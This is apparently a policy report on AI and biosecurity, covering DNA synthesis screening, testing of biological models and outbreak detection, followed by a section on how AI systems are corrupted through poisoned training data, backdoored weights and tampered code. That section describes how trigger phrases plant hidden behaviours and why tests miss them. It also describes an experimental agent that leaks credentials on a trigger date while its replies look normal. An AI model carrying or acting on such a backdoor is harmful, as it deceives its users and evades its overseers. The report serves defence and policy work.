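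The second risk is also harder to measure than the first. A trial can compare novices with and without a chatbot on safe tasks. An equivalent trial of a biological model would mean asking experts to design the most dangerous virus they could, with and without the model, and then building the results, which would create the danger the trial was meant to assess. Researchers can test designs for harmless viruses or measure single properties, but then they have to guess how far the results apply to dangerous viruses. Pannu acknowledged that experts do not yet agree on which abilities of these models would be dangerous or how to test for them. She and her colleagues have published some first attempts.

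Several prominent developers left data on viruses and toxins out of their models' training as a precaution, according to Pannu, although no government expert panel has told them which data matter most. A model trained without such data should be worse at designing dangerous viruses, but someone with the right data could train it further if its weights are public.

### AI for defence, and the state of public health

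At the December hearing, Matthew McKnight, who runs Ginkgo Bioworks' biosecurity business, put more weight on catching an outbreak early. When Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, asked how AI could help protect people, McKnight said the tools that design new proteins "can be turned around" to interpret a sample, according to excerpts in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*. The aim is to work out what a DNA sequence does, which would help with a threat that is not on any official list of dangerous organisms.

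Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, asked whether there were early warning signs of AI-enabled misuse. McKnight described taking samples at airports and elsewhere, sequencing the DNA in them and using AI to look for known and unfamiliar pathogens. One of his company's tools, developed with the intelligence agencies' research arm, assesses whether an organism has been genetically engineered.

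These answers are consistent with Pannu's account of the risk. She also recommended using AI to spot outbreaks, and warned that companies may neglect this because the market offers little reward for defensive work. McKnight's company sells this kind of monitoring, so he had a reason to stress it. Detection would also help against the second risk, because it can work even if the designer is an expert who never asked a chatbot for help. But it starts only after a pathogen is in the world, and evidence that the pathogen was engineered does not show whether AI was involved.

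Yvette Clarke of New York, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, argued that the country was unprepared to respond to any outbreak. Clarke (2025), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, accused the Trump administration of gutting the health department's workforce and cutting off research grants. She said "it does not matter" whether the next pandemic virus is natural or created by AI.

She is largely right in the case of a hospital short of staff. Beds, vaccines and public trust save lives whatever the source of a virus, and are worth having even if AI turns out to give attackers little help. But the source could matter a great deal if someone had designed the virus to get past existing vaccines, which is one of the cases Pannu fears most. A health service ready for an ordinary influenza pandemic would still have its staff and beds, but would have to wait for a new vaccine.

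## What have witnesses proposed to keep AI from being misused in biology?

Witnesses have proposed controls at each stage of making a biological weapon with AI, and ways to detect an outbreak if the controls fail. People must first collect data, train a model, and use it. The model's output is only text, so they must also obtain the physical material and work with it in a laboratory.

Pannu (2025) made the fullest set of proposals in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, her written statement to the House that December. By November 2026 the White House had issued rules on physical material and some laboratory work, but both sets apply mainly to people who receive federal money.

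### Restricting a small amount of data

Pannu would restrict access to a narrow set of new and sensitive data, because a model trained without detailed data on dangerous viruses should be worse at designing them. Her example is a comprehensive record of how genetic changes in a pandemic pathogen alter its behaviour, which both vaccine designers and attackers would want.

Pannu and her colleagues have proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4. The names resemble the biosafety levels that laboratories use for live organisms. The greater the risk of the data relative to their benefit, the higher their level, and each level adds controls to those of the level below. To judge the risk, the team drew on expert panels and government policies that identify the most worrying experimental results, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily, causes worse disease or escapes immunity.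 Pannu expects the vast majority of biological data to stay as open as they are now.

At the highest levels, scientists would have to use a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. An approved scientist would log in, run the analysis there and take away the results but not a copy of the data. Pannu compared this with limits researchers already accept on health, genetic and financial records, and suggested an existing Department of Energy system as a template.

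The comparison with health records is imperfect because a trained model is much harder to check than the table of averages a scientist usually takes away from a study of patients. Someone can check the table for names, but a model's weights hold some of the information in its training data in a form that is hard to inspect. A secure research environment would therefore need a rule for models as well as one for data. The controls would also come too late for anything already public, which is a good reason to concentrate on new data.

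Pannu asked Congress to have the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) write the official framework. She had support from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology and from more than 100 researchers at a 2025 conference. The conference marked 50 years since biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on limits to genetic engineering. The commission also wants a central Energy Department office to store and manage biological data. Pannu urged Congress to advance a bill based on that idea. The bill would create a "Web of Biological Data" with tiers of access.

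Other plans would increase data sharing. The administration's Genesis Mission is meant to combine federal scientific datasets for use in AI, and a Senate bill, S. 4069, would have NIST set standards to make biological data ready for AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service. Agencies could both share data and limit access to dangerous data if somebody classifies the data before they are pooled. Two bills from September 2026 would have the civilian cyber agency CISA protect biotechnology infrastructure and genetic data systems from malicious actors, according to Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026). That might prevent theft, but it would not stop a laboratory from publishing a dangerous dataset itself.

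### Who should test the models?

CAISI, the government's testing centre, already works with leading AI companies to test how much their language models would help someone pose a biological threat. Pannu said biological AI models had not been tested in the same way. She wants Congress to give CAISI the authority to list which of these models' abilities are dangerous, and enough staff to revise the list at least every six months. The idea came from a National Academies workshop, and the list would be based on an existing one of experiments that could be used for both good and harm.

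CAISI would then work out how to test for those abilities before a developer builds a model and again before its release. Before the model exists, CAISI could only forecast its abilities from its planned size, purpose and training data. The test before release would matter more because Pannu would attach consequences to it. If a model could design many kinds of working viruses, for example, the rules might require the developer to keep its code and weights private, which would be a large change for researchers who are used to publishing both.

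In July 2026 Asad Ramzanali, a former OSTP official, told the Senate Commerce Committee that companies should not be left to certify themselves. A developer that grades its own model benefits if the model passes, and outsiders rarely see which tests it chose not to run. The argument is particularly strong for biological models. In 2024 an international group of developers of these models signed a statement committing them to safety evaluations, but according to Pannu, developers still often skipped the evaluations at the end of 2025. Some of the developers who skipped them may never have signed, which is a weakness of any voluntary pledge.

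Government testing would be hard to staff, because CAISI would need people who understand both virology and machine learning, and the companies can pay them more. Many biological models also come from academic groups, which can't handle months of delay as easily as OpenAI can. To limit these problems, Pannu proposed keeping the list short, though specialists had not agreed on what belonged on it when she testified.

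According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that developers of frontier models be required to test for catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, publish the results and answer to a government agency. But a rule for frontier developers could miss a small, specialised model that designs viruses, the kind Pannu thinks policymakers neglect. A Senate bill, S. 3952, would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI and guard against its use in making biological and chemical threats.

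None of these proposals is law. A July 2026 White House policy on high-risk research does not prohibit purely computational work, including building models that could design new organisms, unless it involves an entity of concern, such as a hostile country. The November policy on synthetic DNA puts its duties on suppliers and their customers. Neither policy would generally stop an American developer from publishing the weights of a model that designs viruses.

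### How does a supplier screen an order for DNA?

Gene synthesis companies make physical DNA from sequence files that customers send them. Researchers order it for routine work on drugs, crops and vaccines. An AI-designed genome cannot infect anyone until somebody builds it, so the supplier is in a good position to stop an attacker, whichever AI model the attacker used.

Gene synthesis suppliers have screened orders for about twenty years. Chemists made poliovirus from scratch in 2002, and private firms began writing screening software a few years later, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). More than 30 leading suppliers, most of them American, now follow a voluntary code. The usual procedure, gene synthesis screening, has five steps.

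1. **Customer check.** The supplier confirms who is ordering and whether the person or institution has a legitimate use for the DNA.
2. **Sequence comparison.** Software compares the order with databases of DNA from known pathogens and toxins. Under the 2024 federal framework it looked at each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).
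3. **Review.** If the software finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use. Many matches have an innocent explanation, since vaccine researchers need parts of dangerous viruses.
4. **Refusal or shipment.** The supplier decides whether to make the DNA.
5. **Record.** The supplier keeps a record of the order. Health department guidance, ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends that everyone who transfers a sequence of concern does the same.

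Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, calls the screening of orders "largely an honor system". He argues that a supplier that skips screening may win the sale, because screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away (Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). Screening by only some firms is not enough, because an attacker needs just one supplier that doesn't screen.

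Benchtop synthesizers are another weak point. They make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the sequence unless the machine has a built-in check.

AI creates a third problem. Most screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, and an AI design tool can change a sequence so that it looks less familiar but may still do the same thing. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., *Science*, 2025) found that the tools suppliers used could not reliably detect redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. The researchers then developed and deployed patches that greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to work.

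The study shows that researchers can find and fix a gap of this kind before anyone is known to have used it. Because it was done on computers, it does not show that the redesigned proteins would have been harmful. Design tools keep improving, and each new generation may need another fix, so someone has to be responsible for looking for new gaps.

The 2024 framework was due to address the same weakness. Ram (2026) explained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that from 13 October 2026 suppliers had to start catching sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. This is the right aim but a difficult one, because scientists cannot always tell what a protein does from its sequence. Eleven days before the change, the guidance meant to explain it to suppliers had still not come out.

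### Eighteen months from the order to the policy

The Biden administration's 2024 framework told recipients of federal research money to buy DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. Suppliers vouched for their own compliance. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework and add a way to enforce it. The order also called for a legislative proposal to cover buyers without federal money.

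The deadline passed in early August 2025. The government's page for the old rules, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, carried a notice that agencies would revise or replace them. In December, Pannu told the House subcommittee that the delay had left the industry without regulatory clarity and suggested that members call for the release of the new framework.

Early in 2026, senators from both parties had a bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), that would require suppliers to screen their orders and customers and would have federal agencies set up a national system. An earlier bill, the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, was the first to propose mandatory standards, and Representative Julia Brownley, a California Democrat, led a letter from five Republicans and five Democrats urging the White House to impose them, according to Americans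 for Responsible Innovation (2026).

The widest show of support came on 3 June 2026, in an open letter that called on legislators to require screening of synthetic DNA and the equipment that makes it. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) describes the signatories as life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials. There were 69 signatories, according to the biotechnology commission's newsletter (NSCEB (2026)). They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which co-organised the letter (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)).

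The DNA makers' signatures are more informative than the AI companies' because the DNA makers were asking for rules on their own business, although a rule that also bound cheaper rivals would help them. The letter was easy for the AI companies to sign because it asked for a safeguard at a stage of the process that others handle.

Later that month Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, wrote to OSTP asking whether it was considering tighter rules on DNA synthesis and what further powers it needed from Congress (Office of Senator Ossoff (2026)). The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline.

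The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives the best account of the policy's terms. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders of 50 nucleotides or more with NIST-verified software, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine may run only jobs that a verified screening program has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

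The main advance is that DNA suppliers no longer judge their own screening. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences and test the suppliers' screening by trying to get past it. A violation can bring immediate loss of funding and up to five years without federal money, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting by *Science*.

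But Endy doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much in so little time. The policy, which is due to take full effect in October 2027, makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Endy had told a Senate Commerce subcommittee on 21 July that NIST has full laboratories for physics and chemistry but only two modest divisions for biology, both inside the chemistry laboratory. He wanted a Biological Measurement Laboratory to help the country compete with China, and did not mention screening. NIST's duties under the November policy give Congress a second reason to build one.

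### Who can still buy DNA without a check?

The November policy gets its force from federal funding, so its protection depends on the buyer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's reading of it comes to this:

| Buyer | Supplier | Does the policy require screening? |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of federal life-science funding | Certified | Yes |
| Recipient of federal life-science funding | Not certified | The buyer may not use this supplier |
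| Private buyer | Also serves federally funded customers | No, though the supplier may choose to screen everyone |
| Private buyer | Serves only private customers | No |

The last row is the most worrying. A supplier with no federally funded customers gains nothing from certification and saves money by skipping the checks. Under the policy, agencies should apply it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but it has no means to ensure this. An attacker is also unlikely to be using a federal grant, although someone inside a funded laboratory could misuse its account.

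The policy may still do some good where it doesn't formally apply. Once a supplier has paid for verified software and trained staff, it may find it simpler to use one procedure for every customer than to maintain two. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes companies will do this, though he thinks some of the policy's key terms are still vague and expects a heavy workload for universities' biosafety officers.

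Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out other limits of the policy in the same article. It applies only in the United States and only to new benchtop machines, so it doesn't cover the many already in use. It encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but doesn't require it. Scientists can also alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA.

Only Congress can bind every supplier in the country. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, early in the session that starts in January 2027. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules for all suppliers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines, and NIST would test screening software against AI-designed sequences. A law would also be harder to undo than an executive policy, which the next president can replace just as this one replaced the 2024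 framework. California has its own bill, AB 1864, but Gammack warns that a supplier could get around a patchwork of state rules.

Even Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, does not expect complete coverage soon. By 2030 it wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If one supplier in five still did not screen, an attacker who knew which ones would have little trouble placing a dangerous order. Monrad and colleagues therefore want governments and companies to limit what they disclose, so that nobody can easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. This is sensible, but it makes it harder for the public and Congress to judge how well the system works.

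### Would mandatory screening hurt American biotechnology?

On 16 September 2026 a House Science subcommittee held a hearing called "Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity". The House Science Committee lists Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute, Joshua Hodges of the Hoover Institution and Gronvall as witnesses. According to Legis1, the full committee had already been asking federal agencies what extra powers or resources they needed to protect both American biotechnology and the public.

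In *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* (2026), Franz argues that DNA screening involves hardly any of the trade-off implied by the hearing's title. She says economic interests, security interests and the industry's own expertise all favour a universal rule. Her argument fits Gammack's complaint that careful firms lose orders to careless ones, since a universal rule would remove that disadvantage. Pannu added that foreign suppliers would have to meet American standards to sell in the American market.

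The most specific estimate comes from a British analysis cited in *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), in which screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. The paper predicts a broadly similar result in the United States. The costs, such as software, staff and delayed orders, are fairly easy to estimate, but the benefits are much less certain because they depend on how likely an attack is, how many people it would harm and how often screening would stop it. Nobody has good figures for any of these. The ratio leaves some room for error, though, since screening would still pay for itself if the true benefit were only 29% of the estimate.

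Average compliance costs can also obscure differences between suppliers. A large supplier spreads the cost of a compliance team over far more orders than a start-up does, so established firms may welcome rules that keep newcomers out. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists this danger, known as regulatory capture, among the main challenges for the policy. Hovde and colleagues think that uniform standards would prevent it. That is more likely if the government accepts free screening software. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says suppliers could already use open-source screening programs under the 2024 framework.

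Badly designed screening rules could harm American biotechnology, which Endy told the Senate was losing ground to a better organised competitor. He said the United States would lose its lead if it stumbled on basic research or tools, and that an institute in Shenzhen had 5,000 people ready to build on discoveries made elsewhere. DNA synthesis is one of the tools he had in mind, and the first of the twelve measures he gave senators is who is best in the world at building DNA. A check on DNA orders would therefore do real damage if it held up each innocent order for a week, but not if it took seconds and sent only a few orders to a human reviewer.

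Endy's longer-term goal would make screening harder. He wants people to be able to download a DNA sequence and grow a product locally, which would make supplies of medicines and materials more resilient. But screening works best while a limited number of companies make most of the DNA. If machines for writing DNA became as common as printers, each would need built-in screening, as the November policy now requires for new machines, and governments would have to worry about people tampering with it.

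Gronvall's reservation about screening is more about priorities than cost. 王 reports that she considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and that she wants more money for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other measures that would help in any pandemic. The federal government can fund both, and screening costs much less than hospitals. But she is right that announcing a new DNA policy is easier than preparing a health service well.

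### When does someone review an AI-designed organism?

Laboratories are the last place to stop a dangerous design before anyone makes it. In the United States, no single federal law governs laboratory safety and security. The Congressional Research Service says the only programme with enforceable legal penalties covers a list of organisms and toxins. An AI-designed virus might not be on that list.

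Other laboratories follow guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which Pannu thinks AI has made out of date. The guidelines assume that a scientist chooses each genetic change and can tell a safety reviewer what it is for. With a generative model, the scientist may describe a goal and receive designs that draw on anything in the training data. Pannu wants the NIH to say at what stage a human expert must review these designs and how that expert should decide which precautions to require. It makes sense to hold the review before anyone builds the first design, because the organism will already exist by the time there are laboratory results.

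She also objected that existing rules rank pathogens mostly by their danger to laboratory staff, so a virus that could cause a pandemic may be ranked lower than its danger to society warrants. She would merge the NIH guidelines with those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, tighten the rules for potential pandemic pathogens, and make compliance a condition of federal funding.

The White House addressed part of this problem on 20 July 2026 in its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the policy limits federal funding for risky research abroad and for dangerous gain-of-function research, which broadly means giving a pathogen harmful new abilities. It covers AI-designed organisms once a laboratory plans to make them, if the result would meet the definition of dangerous gain of function.

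NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that the policy treats some research as too risky to pursue and holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for reporting risks, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). That gives funded laboratories a strong reason to examine a design before building it. It remains unclear how well anyone can judge whether a genome no one has seen before would be dangerous. According to the policy, stopping such work at every American institution would take a new law, so privately funded laboratories remain outside it, as they do for DNA.

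### Detection when prevention fails

The monitoring McKnight described to the House looks for unfamiliar DNA in samples from airports and elsewhere, and it does not depend on how a pathogen originated. It could catch one from a natural outbreak, a laboratory accident, or an attacker's own benchtop machine, where no supplier would have checked the DNA.

Early warning is valuable because infections multiply. If cases double every three days, a country that acts a week sooner starts with about a fifth as many infections. Pannu suggested detecting outbreaks earlier by combining several kinds of data, such as DNA from wastewater, people's searches for symptoms and readings from wearable devices. No single source would have to be conclusive. A rise in searches for "fever" means little by itself, but it would justify an urgent investigation in a city whose wastewater also contains an unknown virus.

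The difficulty is false alarms, because wastewater and airport samples are full of harmless, uncatalogued microbes. Software that flagged every unfamiliar sequence would soon overwhelm the people who check the alerts. A useful test of McKnight's proposal would measure how many days of warning the system would have given in past outbreaks and how many false alarms it raises each month. The public excerpts of his testimony give neither figure. Congress would need both, and an estimate of how quickly health departments could act on a warning, before paying for a national network.

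## How can AI systems be corrupted through their data, models and code?

On 11 May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, two House Science subcommittees held a joint hearing on the security of open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and change. Three of the four witnesses spoke mainly about ordinary programs, while Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology spoke about AI.

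Lohn (2022) wrote in *Securing the Digital Commons* that most AI developers download a dataset, a trained model and some programming tools, then adjust them for a new task. ImageNet, a famous collection of labelled pictures, took two and a half years and $500,000 to build, and its creator released it for free. By building on shared tools, Google cut its Translate program from 500,000 lines of code to 500 and made it work better.

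A developer who works this way has to trust every supplier. Lohn described attacks on the data, the trained model and the code, and added that these resources are only as secure as the organisations that provide them.

### How many poisoned documents does it take?

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Lohn's examples were a dishonest online worker who mislabels the data and a hacker who gets into the developer's network. Poisoning is easier with language models, because their developers collect much of the training text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

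If a few hundred web pages contain an odd phrase followed by gibberish, a model trained on them learns to write gibberish after that phrase. Little in the rest of the training corrects this if the phrase appears nowhere else. The phrase is called a trigger, and the hidden behaviour it sets off is called a backdoor. The model works normally without the trigger, so its owner has no reason to suspect anything.

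Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models almost impossible to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data.

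Poisoning the training text with 100 documents did not work, but 250 were enough for models of every size, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In one earlier study, the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training text, which would be about 155,000 documents for the largest models.

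Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They trained a model to answer harmful requests that contained the trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

These results make Lohn's warning more serious, because they suggest that a bigger training set offers little protection. But 13 billion weights is small for a current model, and gibberish is simple to teach. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. A real attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters, which the researchers did not.

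### Why do tests of a finished model miss backdoors?

Instead of tampering with training data, an attacker can offer a compromised model for download. Lohn told the subcommittees that there was no good way to know whether such a model had a backdoor, and that a backdoor could survive after a developer adapted the model for a new task. Retraining corrects the errors a model makes on the new data, and the backdoor causes none if its trigger never appears in that data.

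A model's weights are billions of unlabeled numbers, which an engineer can't read line by line like an ordinary program. Testers mostly have to run the model and watch what it does, and they will see a backdoor only if they happen on its trigger. A trigger of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 could be any of 125 trillion combinations, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about four years.

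The trigger can be a date instead of a phrase. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an experimental open-weight agent that sends out login credentials when the computer's date is in 2026, while still doing what the user asked and giving the usual reply. Someone who tested it in 2025, or who read only its replies, would not have noticed the leak.

The main American attempt to solve this problem was TrojAI, a programme that the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, started in 2020. NIST ran competitions in which teams tried to tell poisoned models from clean ones. In 2022 Lohn told Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that a reliable detector would be great but that the country should not rely on that approach alone, according to the printed record from the U.S. House of Representatives.

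The final results support him. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detecting trojans. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but it works best on small models and needs other models for comparison. The other works backwards from the model to reconstruct a possible trigger. It was arguably the more successful, but it takes far more computing power.

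In one round on language models, the four best detectors separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly, but every trigger in that test worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst results were little better than guessing. The sample is small, but an attacker may well accept an unreliable trigger, because one that works half the time will still work often if thousands of people use the model.

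Detectors also sometimes flag accidental flaws as sabotage. A model may, for example, learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them without any attacker's involvement. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural" Trojans. They are still worth finding, because an attacker could exploit them too.

A newer scanner from Microsoft found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The poisoned models in that test always produced a fixed output. On a harder task, in which the backdoor made models write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most of the six models. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights.

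Thirteen clean models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare, because the true rate could be as high as 20%. If one downloaded model in 1,000 were poisoned, even a 5% false-alarm rate would lead staff to investigate about 50 clean models for every poisoned one.

Another method monitors a model in use and compares its answers with those of a safe version. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false positives, so every error was a backdoor the method missed. Monitoring a model may be more promising than searching for its trigger, because the defender does not have to guess the trigger. For an agent like the one in *SilentCall*, the monitor would have to check actions as well as words.

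According to Reese and colleagues, nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty without damaging the model's normal performance. An agency that finds one should therefore replace the model if it can.

### Attacks on the code

AI systems also depend on shared code libraries, some with thousands of contributors around the world. Lohn gave the example of a flaw in code that shrinks pictures to the size a vision system needs. The flaw let attackers substitute one image for another, so a person checking the original picture would see something different from what the model received.

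Reviewers have a better chance of finding tampering in code than in weights. Brian Behlendorf, who ran the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, told the same hearing about University of Minnesota researchers who deliberately submitted a flawed change to Linux, the widely used operating system. He said its maintainers noticed within about five days and banned the whole university from contributing.

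Linux has many attentive reviewers, but many smaller libraries have only one or two maintainers. Behlendorf said that in some recent cases the maintainers themselves had slipped in something harmful. Lauren Knausenberger, then the Air Force's chief information officer, warned that scanning tools mostly look for mistakes and will not necessarily detect malicious code. Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, later wrote to the National Cyber Director about malicious packages in open-source code, according to JD Supra's *Recent Inquiry from Senate Intelligence Committee Chair Puts Spotlight on Security Concerns*.

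### What became of Lohn's remedies?

Lohn asked Congress to support trusted copies of common datasets, models and tools, perhaps through NIST or a planned National AI Research Resource. A trusted copy protects against tampering that happens after someone has checked the original. The keeper publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the file, and anyone who downloads the file can recalculate it. If the two hashes differ, the file has changed. This check can't detect poisoning that was already in the original, because the hashes will still match.

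The Air Force already had something similar for ordinary software. Knausenberger described Iron Bank, a public repository whose staff confirm who supplied the code, scan it for flaws and keep it up to date. For AI, Lohn said even a label would be an improvement, such as an A for a model with a known maker and history and a C for one made by strangers. In June 2023 the investor Shahin Farshchi was still urging the House Science Committee to authorise and fund the research resource, mainly to provide computing power to researchers and start-ups, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2023), *House Hearing on AI*.

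Lohn also wanted money for audits and basic maintenance, which attract few volunteers. Behlendorf put the cost of a thorough outside review at $50,000 to $100,000 per project, so reviewing 100 important projects would cost $5 million to $10 million, which is cheap compared with one serious breach. His foundation and its partners presented a plan the same week to spend about $150 million over two years on open-source security, according to OpenSSF (2022). He told the subcommittees that industry's efforts still lacked the resources they needed. Such an audit would find flaws in a library, but its findings go out of date when the code changes, and auditors cannot read a model's weights in the same way.

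Lohn next proposed that agencies list their most important AI systems and the resources behind them. A software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, would make that easier. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, an agency with such lists can quickly see which of its systems use that library. But the list cannot show that a component is safe, and it would be of little use against poisoning unless it also named the datasets and the original model.

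The government had partly adopted this idea before Lohn spoke. President Biden's 2021 cybersecurity order directed agencies to use software bills of materials, and Behlendorf said it had been "tremendously helpful" in creating demand for them. But Amélie Koran of the Atlantic Council, a former federal technology official, said such mandates add reporting work for agencies and can shut out small suppliers. Her objection is fair when the paperwork is slow, but it is weaker for a software bill of materials, which a computer can generate as it builds the program.

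Finally, Lohn wanted AI experts on the teams that attack and defend the government's own systems. These experts could look for weaknesses that ordinary security staff would not think of, such as a trigger hidden in a picture, though they would still be limited by today's detectors. Almost four years later, Reese and colleagues were still recommending a dedicated "AI Red Team" or certification body for organisations that use AI in critical systems.

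### Chinese models inside American products

Lohn said that developers usually start from the best model they can download, and warned that if that model came from an adversary, Americans would have to choose between capability and security. When he gave this warning in 2022, most of the leading models came from the United States or its allies.

By June 2026 Americans were facing that choice. At the House Homeland Security subcommittee's hearing on frontier models, Jack Cable of Corridor said companies used Chinese models because they performed best. He said the United States had no frontier open-weight models, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026). Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum said foreign developers used to take 12 to 18 months to match American models, but now took about four to six. He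 attributed part of the change to distillation.

Andy Ogles, the subcommittee's chairman, was particularly worried about AI coding tools built on foreign models. According to Hendrix's transcript, he said AI now writes software faster than people can review it. A coding model with a backdoor could write sound code for most customers but leave a weakness in the code for one. The finished software might contain no AI at all, so a buyer checking it for Chinese models would find none. Running the model on an American server would keep the customer's data in the country but wouldn't remove any backdoor from the model's weights.

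Nobody in the committee's accounts of its 2026 hearings reported finding such a backdoor in a Chinese model. The evidence of censorship is stronger. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Industry Leaders Warn of Security Risks From PRC Technologies in U.S. Markets* (2026), Vince Fong, a California Republican, said at a March hearing on Chinese AI and robotics that DeepSeek sometimes gave an accurate answer on subjects such as Taiwan and then erased it. Max Fenkell of Scale AI replied that companies must pass a test of compliance with Chinese law before releasing a model in China.

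An answer that appears and then vanishes suggests a filter outside the model. Someone who downloads the weights would not get that filter, but the developer may also have trained some censorship into the weights. If so, a company using the model to summarise news could unknowingly repeat the omissions.

Robots add a physical risk. Matthew Malchano of Boston Dynamics told the March hearing that a compromised robot was like a hostile person inside the building, able to photograph materials or wreck an assembly line. Michael Robbins, head of a trade group for makers of drones and other uncrewed systems, wanted Congress to act before Chinese firms dominated robotics as they had dominated drones. Both men represented competitors of the Chinese firms. Malchano's description of the danger is still correct, but it also applies to hacked American robots.

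### The case for open models

Cable proposed countering Chinese open-weight models with American ones that had safeguards and that other developers could build on. In 2022, Lohn had similarly told Obernolte that his main suggestion was to develop competitive American models. Obernolte objected that the country could not build a better model every time a rival released one. Lohn replied that it should choose the applications it cared about most and stay near the front in those. This is more realistic than trying to lead in every application, although the list would have to include coding, where thousands of companies may use the same model.

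Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, made a broader case for open models to the House Science Committee in 2023. He said that 15,000 companies and other organisations were using his platform to collaborate on AI, and that open models would help the United States keep its lead. His business depends on people sharing models, but he also described small, specialised models that large companies might not bother to make, for tasks such as translation and speech recognition.

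Openness may also improve security. Knausenberger said that more people examine open-source software, so they often find and fix its problems sooner. She contrasted it with SolarWinds, a commercial program that attackers had infected for months before anyone knew. The argument is weaker for open-weight models, because outsiders can download and test the weights but cannot read them. Reese and colleagues wrote that TrojAI could begin work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023. Restricting open models would therefore also limit research on how to secure them.

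### Models that find flaws in other software

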